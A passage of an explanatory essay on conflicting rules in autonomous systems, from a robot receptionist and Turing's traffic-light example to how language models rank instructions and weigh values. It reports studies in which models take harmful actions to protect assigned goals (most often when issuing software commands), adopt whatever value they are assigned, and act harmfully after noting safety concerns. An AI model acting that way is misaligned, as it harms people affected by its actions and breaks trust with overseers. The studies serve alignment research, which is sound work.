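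Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The alarm always gives the robot two minutes, so the ban would end before the deadline. But the shorter ban applies to every fall, so a user who says no is sure of only one minute without a call, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have kept the full four minutes, and the paper does give the smoke alarm priority when it describes how the finished robot would run. A program can find the conflict, but people still have to decide which demand to relax and by how much.

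The same rules had another fault that was not a conflict. An unconscious user cannot agree to a call, so the rules forbade the robot to make one when the user needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues limited the ban to responsive users, so the robot also needed a way to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer. They also checked a possible design for the robot against its rules, and found that it finished its current task before dealing with an emergency because it had no override. In one run, the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and it called for support after five minutes instead of four.

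*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a conflict much like the receptionist's. A system is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's consent settings change to forbid that kind of tracking. The system's controller gets stuck because continuing would violate the new consent rule and stopping would fail to meet the monitoring goal.

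Rules can also be free of conflicts and still give a terrible answer. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. Its designers gave lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe a value of 10. When a fire broke out at night, people needed the lights to see their way out. Turning them on counted as a bad means to a good end, so the house would not evacuate anyone. The rules were consistent, but the designers had not noticed what they implied, and those who first presented the system could not agree on how to repair it.

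Designers can ensure that a machine can always obey a small set of rules within a model, and this is worth doing. When they find a conflict, they can always remove it by adding an exception, but they are then resolving the conflict themselves. Even when two people are dying and only one robot is there to help, it can obey the rule "help at least one of them".

### Red and green at once

A model checker examines only the situations in the model. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) mentions the rules "stop at a red light" and "go at a green one", and asks what happens if a fault makes both lights show. If an engineer's model allows only one colour at a time, the checker will correctly find no conflict in the model, but a car that meets the faulty light will still face one. Adding the fault to the model covers that case, but not a light that shows no colour or a police officer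 who waves the car through on red.

Turing considered what a driver should do if a fault made red and green traffic lights appear together. He thought one might decide that it is safest to stop, but added that this decision could cause further difficulty later. He concluded that it appears to be impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality. Taken literally, this conclusion is too strong, because the rule "in any case not listed here, stop" covers every eventuality. The hard part is finding rules that cover everything and give acceptable results. Stopping, for example, is not acceptable if there is an ambulance behind. Calinescu and colleagues quote Turing on this point and say that it is difficult to determine when a set of rules is sufficient.

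Turing raised the example to answer an argument that people cannot be machines. The argument is that if each of us had a definite set of rules of conduct, we would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so we are not machines. The conclusion does not follow, because the premises leave open the possibility that people are machines without having such rules. Similarly, if every courier is a visitor, someone who is not a courier may still be a visitor.

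Turing suspected that the argument also confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", are precepts that an agent can be aware of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". An agent with incomplete rules of conduct may still have complete laws of behaviour, and we could not easily rule that out by watching it. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

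The distinction matters for the receptionist robot too. When its two rules require incompatible actions, its program and circuits still determine what it does next. It might carry on, turn round or crash. None of these requires an act of creation, and acting at all is not evidence that the robot has resolved the conflict well.

### Minsky against consistency

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1974 paper on how machines might represent knowledge that he thought consistency was neither necessary nor even desirable in a developing intelligent system. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) gives some of his reasons. Mathematicians build long chains of definitions in which each link depends on as few others as possible, so one mistake breaks the whole chain and they notice it at once. Minsky thought this was fine for mathematics but bad for everyday thinking, because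 minds will always have some wrong beliefs. A child who understands "three" by counting, by matching and by recognising shapes can switch to another method when one fails.

Marvin Minsky also argued that a machine built on logic need not behave logically. Engineers can use logic to explain a computer's circuits, but he thought it was a mistake to conclude that the circuits can only do logic, like working out what houses are for from how bricks work. *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, gives the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who declared a chess-playing "machine" a fraud because it sometimes lost. Poe reasoned that a real machine would be perfectly logical. There was in fact a person hidden inside, but Poe's reason was a bad one, because logical language can describe illogical reasoning. Minsky thought logic was useful for testing ideas and explaining them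 to others, but not for determining which ideas to produce.

This second argument shows that "a perfectly logical machine" is ambiguous. The receptionist robot's circuits may work flawlessly while it follows two conflicting rules or holds two contradictory beliefs, so its conflict does not reveal a flaw in its circuits' logic.

Logicists, who think that intelligent machines should represent what they know in formal logic, have an answer to both arguments. Patrick Hayes's "In Defence of Logic" (1977) defends logic as an account of what a machine's symbols mean, which leaves open how the machine thinks, including how it chooses its next idea. Turing had already suggested how a machine might choose. Many steps are permissible at each stage of a proof, and he proposed giving the machine further instructions about which to try, such as avoiding a method that has proved slower than another. He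 thought these choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, even though both are sound.

A logicist can also point out that a machine needs some logic even to notice that two of its beliefs or rules conflict. Default rules, like those in Horty's system, let a machine withdraw a conclusion and keep reasoning.

Both sides have a point, but they are mostly discussing different stages. A robot in use should be able to keep working despite a false belief or a clash between rules, as Minsky wanted. While designers are writing its rules, the fragility he disliked is useful, because they would much rather discover the conflict between the fall and the fire before the robot is in use. Minsky's argument is also more about beliefs than demands. A mind with many connected ideas can get by with a few false ones, but a robot that holds two incompatible instructions and has no way to choose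 between them can't help the user on the floor.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, can seem to support the claim that even a perfectly logical agent must face dilemmas. The theorem applies to formal theories that include a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency.

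Under the theorem, these theories can still be free of contradictions, and another theory may be able to prove that they are. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved this for ordinary arithmetic, using a principle from outside it. The receptionist's designers can likewise check its rules from outside. If they use a finite model, they can in principle go through every case.

A dilemma also differs from an unprovable statement because it requires an agent to perform two acts it cannot combine, rather than leaving it with a question its own methods cannot answer. The robot's two rules involve no arithmetic, and they conflict because somebody has walked through a door. Proving the rules consistent would not help the robot, because they are already consistent and still cannot both be obeyed in every situation.

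Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would cause practical trouble for a machine that refused to act until it had proved its own reasoning free of contradictions. If its reasoning was sound and included enough arithmetic, it would never find the proof and so would never act. With that much arithmetic, finding a proof would be worse, because it would mean the reasoning contained a contradiction. In classical logic, a contradictory theory proves every claim, including the claim that it is consistent.

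### When a choice takes too long

A physical machine can fail to carry out its rules even if they never conflict. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that an agent cannot be sure of making a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values. The principle is named after Buridan's donkey, which starves because it cannot choose between two equally distant piles of hay.

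Suppose the receptionist robot turns its head towards the newcomer if he seems urgent enough. A faint sign of urgency leaves the head at 0 degrees, facing the first visitor, and a strong one turns it to 90 degrees within two seconds. If the angle after two seconds changes continuously with the strength of the sign, some strengths must leave the head somewhere in between. The same is true after two minutes or any other fixed time, although the range of strengths that leave it in between may become extremely small. The argument applies however the robot decides, as long as small changes in the input cannot produce sudden jumps in the result. Lamport takes this to be true of physical systems, though he admits that no experiment could prove it.

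Computer engineers met a problem much like the receptionist's. Before each instruction, a processor has to check whether a device such as a keyboard or disk drive has signalled that it needs attention. If 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes, the processor may check just as the voltage is passing 2.5. Some of its circuits may then treat the signal as a yes and others as a no. It would hardly matter whether the processor dealt with the device now or one instruction later, as long as it chose one. Lamport thinks that some computers probably failed once or twice a week before designers recognised the problem.

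A timeout rule, such as "if you have not decided after two seconds, carry on", does not solve the problem. A decision might arrive just as the two seconds run out, and the robot would then have to decide whether it had come in time. Lamport makes the same objection to a rule that a driver at a railway crossing should stop whenever he cannot decide whether it is safe to cross, since the driver must still decide whether he can decide.

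Tossing a coin does not remove the problem either. Random vibrations make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands near the edge by chance, a vibration is as likely to keep it there as to knock it off.

Timeouts and coin tosses are still useful for other problems. A timeout stops a robot from spending a minute on a calculation while the newcomer waits, which is a far more common cause of delay. A coin toss settles a tie between options the machine has already scored as equal. Once the robot has stored its estimate of p as a number, it can compare that number with 2/19 in a fixed number of steps, so the problem arises only when a sensor converts a continuous signal into the stored number.

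For a circuit, the practical remedy is to allow a little more time. The probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If the probability fell to a tenth with every microsecond, it would be one in ten billion after ten microseconds. That delay would do no harm in a lobby. The driver at the crossing has less time to spare, because a few seconds of hesitation can leave him on the track when the train arrives.

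## What language models do when their instructions or values conflict

Most of the rules discussed so far are formulas that their designers can check one at a time. A language model follows instructions in ordinary English. It is a program that learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, and its makers then trained it to answer requests in ways people find acceptable. Nobody specified how much weight it should give to candour relative to kindness, for example. To find out how it settles a conflict, researchers have to put it in one and record what it does.

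A company could use a language model as a receptionist and tell it both to finish every conversation and to answer everyone who arrives, instructions that conflict when someone arrives mid-conversation. The model's developer has probably trained it to handle such conflicts, and at least one developer has published its aims for that training.

### Ranking instructions by who gave them

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. Its October 2025 edition assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority.

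| Level | Source of the instruction | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec | nothing |
| System | OpenAI | root |
| Developer | a company that builds a product on the model | root and system |
| User | the person using the product | all the levels above |
| Guideline | defaults in the Model Spec | anything above, even by implication |

Web pages and documents that the model reads have no authority unless somebody with authority grants it. The model should collect every instruction that might apply, then drop those that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those it suspects are mistakes. It should follow the rest.

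Language models can resolve conflicts between instructions with a priority ordering and default rules. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request overrides the default guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentioned swearing. Below the root level, an instruction's rank depends on who gives it, not on what is at stake. Suppose a company uses a model at its reception desk and has told it never to break off a conversation, and a newcomer asks for help because a colleague has collapsed. The company is the developer and the newcomer is a user, so by rank alone the company's instruction wins.

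The best solution may be for the model to respect the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. A company that forbids interruptions almost certainly wants an exception when someone is dying in its car park. But the model has to think about the particular case to recognize this, and a ranking was supposed to make that unnecessary.

If the company put both rules in a single message, they have the same rank and neither is later, so the order of authority doesn't determine which one applies. If it sent them separately, the later one takes precedence. Recency helps identify what somebody wants now, because people change their minds, but it is a poor way to judge whether a conversation matters more than an emergency.

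OpenAI's fallback for its highest-ranked rules is that "when two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction." This works better for a model than it would for the receptionist in the lobby, whose rule about newcomers requires her to act. Most root rules are prohibitions, and a machine that does nothing usually obeys all the prohibitions at once. The fallback is weaker for a model halfway through a long task. If it has moved half of a company's records to a new server, stopping may leave the company with no usable copy.

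OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The following March, it defended its whole approach in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI wants people to write down a model's priorities where others can dispute them, rather than rely on a clever model to work out the right act from a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but argues that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

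This is close to the modest version of the argument that logic is not enough, in which the two rules need a further premise that somebody has to supply. OpenAI does not want the model to supply that premise by weighing everything according to the good of humanity. Benefiting humanity is the company's aim, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that aim on their own initiative, because they would then be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them. Whoever writes the root rules also settles some of those questions, but fewer of them, and the public can read the answers.

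In some places, OpenAI also replaces the ranking with weighing. When a model acts for somebody, by changing files or sending messages, OpenAI wants it to avoid irreversible steps, keep its actions in proportion to the task, cause few bad surprises, and balance all this against finishing quickly. OpenAI offers these considerations "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule" and attaches no weights to them, an approach similar to Ross's.

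All of this describes a target, and OpenAI admits that the models it sells don't yet fully meet it. Training can lag behind a new edition of the document and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then fail in a new situation. The document is therefore good evidence of which account OpenAI prefers, but weak evidence of what its models do.

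### Five kinds of conflict

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, sort the conflicts that language models meet into five types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A user asks for a summary of her emails without senders' names, then asks who sent one of them. |
| Information | The model's training data and a retrieved news report name different prime ministers. |
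| Ethics | A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. |
| Value | One AI system finds that another has falsified data about a medicine, and sick children depend on that medicine. |
| Preference | A model has to grade a short story, and readers disagree about what makes a story good. |

The list mixes cases that need different treatment. The case of the two prime ministers is a contradiction between beliefs, so the model should find out which source is out of date. The emails may involve no conflict, because the user restricted only what went into the summary, and answering her later question isn't summarising. Even if her two instructions conflict, she gave both, so the later one prevails under OpenAI's ranking.

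The value and preference examples are conflicts in the full sense, and checking facts can't fully resolve them. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should consult trusted outside sources before it acts on a reported emergency. That would help a receptionist that doesn't know whether anyone has really collapsed, but it wouldn't make a reader who likes fast plots enjoy an ambiguous ending. Tang and colleagues conclude that some of these dilemmas can't be reduced to problems a machine could solve, and they ask whether a model should then refuse, present several points of view, or let the user set its priorities in advance. Their main reason is that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing, but as with Sartre's student, one obligation may prevail even if nobody can tell which.

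A model's priorities can be drawn as a graph in which each instruction or value is a point. An arrow runs from A to B if the model favours A when it has to choose between them in a given context. Asimov's laws would form a straight line. A language model's arrows might form a loop, and they can change direction with the context. For example, a novelist may want creativity above factual accuracy, while a researcher may want the reverse.

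A model's priorities threaten its coherence when they form a loop, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A in the same context. Priorities that change with context are not a threat. A model that puts creativity first for a novelist and accuracy first for a researcher may be following one sensible rule about what each of them needs. Tang and colleagues took no measurements, so other studies would have to determine whether real models have loops.

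### From a questionnaire to a conflict

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten language models keep the same priorities in different settings. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with opposing values on opposite sides. Power, for instance, lies opposite universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

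Each model first rated the items in a 40-item questionnaire. A typical item describes somebody who thinks that everyone in the world should have equal opportunities. The models then answered 1,440 questions built from 12 pairs of opposed values and 36 scenarios. In one scenario, a country plans a river project that would make it dominant in its region but devastate the ecosystems of the countries downstream. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each model's average from its scores, so the results measure each value relative to that model's other values.

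The models' priorities changed between the questionnaire and the conflicts. Tradition rose by an average of 0.78 and benevolence (care for people close to you) by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 and universalism by 0.53, with declines in nine and eight models respectively. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the majority direction for each value. Random movement up or down would have given an average of about 6.2, so the agreement is real but less striking than 7.8 out of ten suggests.

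This is evidence against the models having a fixed ranking of values, such as "universalism always comes before tradition", but it is compatible with a stable set of weights. The receptionist robot keeps the same penalties all day, yet it carries on when p is 0.05 and breaks off when p is 0.2. A model's answers to a questionnaire show how far it approves of a value, while its choices in a conflict show what it would give up for that value. Many people would give the same rating to "treat everyone equally" and "look after your family", and then spend their savings on their family.

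The scenarios may also have caused part of the shift. A value's score depends on the story and on which value it was paired with. Hedonism, for example, was paired only with conformity and tradition. The questionnaire had no stories, so separating a change in priorities from a change in subject matter would require asking about the same situation in both the scenarios and the questionnaire.

The researchers next put the models under pressure by telling them that delay would lead to systemic failure, demanding an immediate binding choice and forbidding any compromise. Security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58, and hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47. Tradition, which had risen in every model when the conflicts became concrete, now fell in nine, by an average of 0.54. Stronger and weaker versions of the prompt moved one model, Qwen3-Max, in much the same way. A machine that weighs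 competing values would also respond this way, because a warning that the whole system is about to fail raises the stakes for security.

The models' value priorities were also easy to change deliberately. In one scenario, a government proposes total surveillance of people's data to prevent terrorism. The models answered once with no assigned side, once as a supporter of the targeted value, such as a security official, and once as an opponent, such as a civil-rights activist. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it and lowest when the model argued against it. Zhang and colleagues then told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max that one of the ten values was the supreme principle governing all their decisions. Whichever value they named ranked first, even power, which had previously ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max.

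A model that argues whichever side it is assigned may still have stable priorities. It may rank "argue the side you are asked to argue" above its own default opinion, as OpenAI's ranking would lead one to expect. A barrister can likewise argue for the prosecution on Monday and the defence on Tuesday without changing her mind. So the result doesn't show that these models will believe anything, but it does show that the order a model gives when nobody has assigned it a side is a default.

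When the researchers invited criticism of each value, the answers became unfavourable to six of the ten values in every model. They stayed neutral or favourable towards universalism and self-direction (independent thought and action) in all ten models, and towards security and benevolence in five. Even so, most of the models gave self-direction a lower priority under pressure, so defending a value in the abstract evidently doesn't stop a model from giving it up for another.

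The results depend a good deal on GPT-4o, which both wrote the questions and scored the answers. Its scores agreed with those of three students about as closely as the students' scores agreed with each other.

### Adding up goals and harms

If models resolve conflicts by weighing considerations, it should be possible to measure how much weight they give each one. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tried to do this for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave it conflicts, covering 14 goals and 18 harms, in which it could achieve a goal only by doing some harm.

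They began by keeping the two apart. The model compared pairs of goals and said which would be worse to lose, and it compared pairs of harms and said which was more severe. The researchers then gave each goal a number u, chosen so that the probability of the model judging the loss of goal i worse than the loss of goal j came as close as possible to

1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

When two goals have the same number, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when the numbers differ by 1 and to 95 per cent when they differ by 3. The harms were assigned numbers in the same way.

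Numbers on a line can't form a loop, so a model with many loops in its priorities would fit this formula badly. But the line gave the right direction for 99 per cent of the 91 pairs of goals and 98 per cent of the 153 pairs of harms, which leaves roughly one exception among the goals and three among the harms, all of them near-ties. If the items in an exceptional pair are neighbours on the line, swapping them removes the exception, so there may be no loops at all. The model therefore shows little sign of the loops that Tang and colleagues allow for, though it is only one model, and goals and harms are simpler than the instructions and values they had in mind.

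Jaipersaud and Creager then paired every goal with every harm, which gave 252 conflicts, and made the model answer each with one of two letters. They predicted the log-odds of the harmful answer, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of refusing:

log-odds = a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm).

The formula has only three numbers to fit, a, b and c, and it explained 56 per cent of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it. The goal alone explained 23 per cent and the harm alone 30 per cent. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the 56 per cent only to 59. So a more important goal multiplied the odds of the harmful answer by about the same factor whatever the harm was.

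The model responded to both the importance of its assigned goal and the severity of the harm, and roughly added them up. This is the clearest evidence for weighing in any of these studies. If the model had ranked "do no harm" strictly above its goal, it would have refused however important the goal was, and if it had ranked the goal first, it would have ignored how severe the harm was.

The formula leaves 44 per cent of the variation unexplained, mostly because particular goals and harms counted for more or less than the formula predicts from their place on the line. A formula can also describe choices that the model makes in some other way, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities can describe the choices of someone who has never calculated a utility.

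The harmful answer isn't always wrong. The items range from short delays and routine disruptions to life-threatening injuries and 100 deaths, so a small harm might sometimes serve a very important goal. The measurements show how the model weighed harms against goals, but not whether it weighed them well.

### The same conflict in a different format

A person who has weighed two demands should give the same verdict whether she says it aloud or fills in a form. Jaipersaud and Creager took 94 of their conflicts, put each into a fictional scenario and varied how the model encountered it.

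| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| All the facts given, answer with one of two letters | 37.5% |
| All the facts given, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| All the facts given, issue one of five software commands | 73.8% |
| In a mailbox, with the relevant messages open and the harmful act named as the only way | 45.3% |
| In a mailbox, with the messages open but nothing said about what to do | 25.4% |
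| In a mailbox, with the messages still to find | 2.8% |

Moving from a sentence to a command raised the rate of harmful answers from 47.8 to 73.8 per cent, although the facts, the goal and the harm stayed the same. No version of weighing or ranking justifies that increase. Putting a conflict in a story greatly reduced the rate. According to the researchers' fitted line, a conflict with a 99.9 per cent chance of the harmful answer in the bare two-letter version had about an even chance in the story version. The story mostly preserved the order of the conflicts by how likely they were to produce the harmful answer.

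One explanation is that the model has a fairly stable scale for goals and harms, but the format changes the threshold at which it acts. If the receptionist robot broke off at p = 0.1 when speaking and at p = 0.02 when typing, it would have a serious fault even though it ranked emergencies well.

The last figure in the table, 2.8 per cent, is low mostly because the model rarely reached a decision. In 84 per cent of those runs it neither took the harmful action nor refused it, usually because it hadn't found the right emails. Of the runs that did reach a decision, about 17 or 18 per cent ended in harm, so the low figure isn't evidence that the model had strong scruples. An automated judge sorted the runs, and one of the researchers checked 30 of them by hand and agreed with it on 25.

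The same distinction matters for new options. Jaipersaud and Creager put safe alternatives and appeals to a person into the category of responses that settle on neither the harmful act nor a refusal. That category held about 8 per cent of the answers written as sentences and 13 per cent of the commands, so at most those shares found a third option. The study was poorly suited to finding one, because it used conflicts in which only the harmful act would achieve the goal. Zhang and colleagues' pressure test explicitly ruled out compromise. Neither study shows whether a language model would think of a new option such as whispering "Shuttle?".

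Another experiment tested how strongly a stated choice commits the model to acting on it. The researchers asked the model for its choice, but wrote the answer into the transcript themselves and then told the model to act. The model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time when they had written the harmful option, and about 3 per cent of the time when they had written a refusal. It made little difference whether the model would have been likely to give that answer itself.

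This only superficially resembles the commitment of Bratman's agents. Nothing important changed between the answer and the act, so the model had no reason to reconsider. It may simply have treated the instruction to act as an instruction to do what the transcript said.

### Do the models deliberate?

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière says he thinks language models lack what people use to resolve such conflicts. Companies try to make models helpful, honest and harmless by having people compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Millière thinks this training produces a collection of habits, including one of helping and another of refusing. When a request triggers both, in his view, the model has no process for comparing them and follows whichever habit the wording triggers more strongly.

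People have such habits too. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive moral responses from slow, reflective ones. By reflecting, people can notice a conflict and overrule their first reaction. If a colleague urgently wants someone to bend a security rule, she may feel an impulse to help. She can then ask what would follow from helping, whether there is another way to help and what her employer's policy is. Millière, using Ross's terms, says she has two prima facie obligations and works out what she ought to do all things considered. He grants that people often fail to do this when they are rushed, tired or upset.

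He sets four conditions for real deliberation about norms:

1. The agent reliably notices that two norms conflict, even in an unfamiliar situation.
2. It judges accurately how relevant and how strong each norm is in the case at hand.
3. It resolves the conflict in a principled way, by explicitly weighing the considerations.
4. It then does what its reasoning supports.

Millière looked at two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, and was not persuaded that they answer his criticism. R1's written reasoning sometimes included remarks such as "Need to check if there's any safety concern here", but the model then produced the harmful answer anyway, which fails the fourth condition. He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to reason about its safety policies before it answers. OpenAI used this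 method on o1, which still gave way to 28 per cent of the most effective attempts to trick it in one test.

Jaipersaud and Creager's results support Millière in part. If the form of the reply can turn a refusal into a harmful act, the model isn't judging the strength of each norm accurately, so it fails the second condition. But a pure clash of habits, decided by wording, wouldn't produce a scale that gets 99 per cent of comparisons right, or a rule that predicts choices about goals and harms the model has never seen paired. The model's habits seem to contain a rough sense of what matters, but the way a case is presented can distort it. That is less shallow than Millière suggests, but still not good enough for a machine that can take actions such as sending emails.

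That study tests only the first half of his argument, because its model doesn't reason at length before it answers. His evidence about reasoning models comes from o1 and R1, which much stronger models have since replaced. Their failures don't show that the models of 2026 fail too, though greater ability doesn't show that the newer models succeed. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI still described deliberative alignment as helpful but "not a complete solution".

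Zhang and colleagues tested an older and a newer model from each of four developers, and in three of the four pairs the newer model followed an assigned point of view more consistently. This hardly settles the matter, since a good deliberator would also argue the side it was given. Millière's fourth condition requires comparing a model's written reasoning with its action, which neither study did.

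Researchers could test whether a model deliberates by adapting the technique of writing an answer into the transcript. They could write in the reasoning as well, ending it with "so I should refuse" in one version and "so I should help" in another, and see what the model does. They should also keep the conclusion and change the reasons, replacing "somebody may die" with "somebody wants a signature". If the model acts on any conclusion, however bad the reasons for it, then its actions are consistent with its conclusions but it isn't deliberating.

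Millière's third condition may be too demanding. An agent built by Joyce's method weighs nothing while it operates, yet it can act well in every case its designers foresaw. A trained habit could do the same over a wider range of cases. Millière would answer that habits fail in unfamiliar cases, and that people who want to cause trouble will look for them. This reply is strong for a chatbot that anyone can talk to, but weaker for a receptionist that meets visitors and couriers.

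He also considers the objection that people can deliberate and still get fooled. He replies that they get fooled mostly when something stops them from deliberating, that training helps, and that machines needn't suffer from tiredness or overload. A machine might therefore do better than any person if it had the capacity at all. The reply is plausible, but the receptionist case shows that the situation can also impose a deadline, since even a tireless model has only a few seconds if the person at the door is bleeding.

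A model's written reasoning isn't good evidence that it feels torn, even when it reads that way. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on worked examples of reasoning, so the model would be likely to write "I need to be careful" whether or not it experienced anything. If Millière is right that the written reasoning has little influence on what the model does, it is also an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer. Nor does a single-letter answer to a terrible question show that a model experiences nothing.

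### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Choices between fixed alternatives suggest that at least one older model weighs its values rather than ranking them strictly. These choices don't test OpenAI's ranking, which orders instructions by who gave them. Researchers could test that ranking by holding a developer's rule fixed and making the user's need increasingly serious, from a missed parcel to a missed dose of medicine. A model that follows authority alone should refuse throughout. If it starts to comply at some point, it is either weighing the user's need against the rule or treating the case as one the developer never meant the rule to cover. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the developer state that the rule covers exactly that case.

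Researchers could use the lobby example for most of the other tests. Suppose a language model runs the desk and knows there is a 15 per cent chance that the newcomer has an emergency. Under the original penalties, the expected penalty is 3.85 for carrying on and 3 for breaking off, so a machine that weighs the two should break off. If the researchers then describe a first visitor who would suffer more from the interruption, raising the penalty for breaking off to 5, the same machine should carry on. A machine with a strict ranking should make the same choice both times.

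Commitment is harder to detect, because a robot that weighs its options also has a reason to stay with whoever it is talking to. The researchers would have to remove that reason, perhaps by having the first visitor say that he is happy to wait and giving the newcomer a slightly more pressing need. A robot that weighs its options should then turn to the newcomer, while a committed one may not even consider doing so. By raising the newcomer's need step by step, the researchers could find out how pressing it must be to get through the committed robot's filter.

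A test of whether a model can find new options must include one for it to find. For example, the model could have a way to message a colleague in the next room that the description of the conflict doesn't mention. The researchers would also run the scenario without the colleague, and count separately the runs in which the model helped both visitors, passed the decision to someone else, or stalled. Otherwise, they could mistake stalling for finding a new option.

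A final test would check whether the model, after dealing with the newcomer, goes back to the first visitor, apologises and finishes the answer. Models learn from a great deal of polite text and may apologise to everybody, so the researchers should include a bystander to whom the model promised nothing. If the model makes amends to the visitor but only acknowledges the bystander, it is keeping track of who had a claim on it. Ross would expect a good agent to do that, and so would those who think some dilemmas are genuine.
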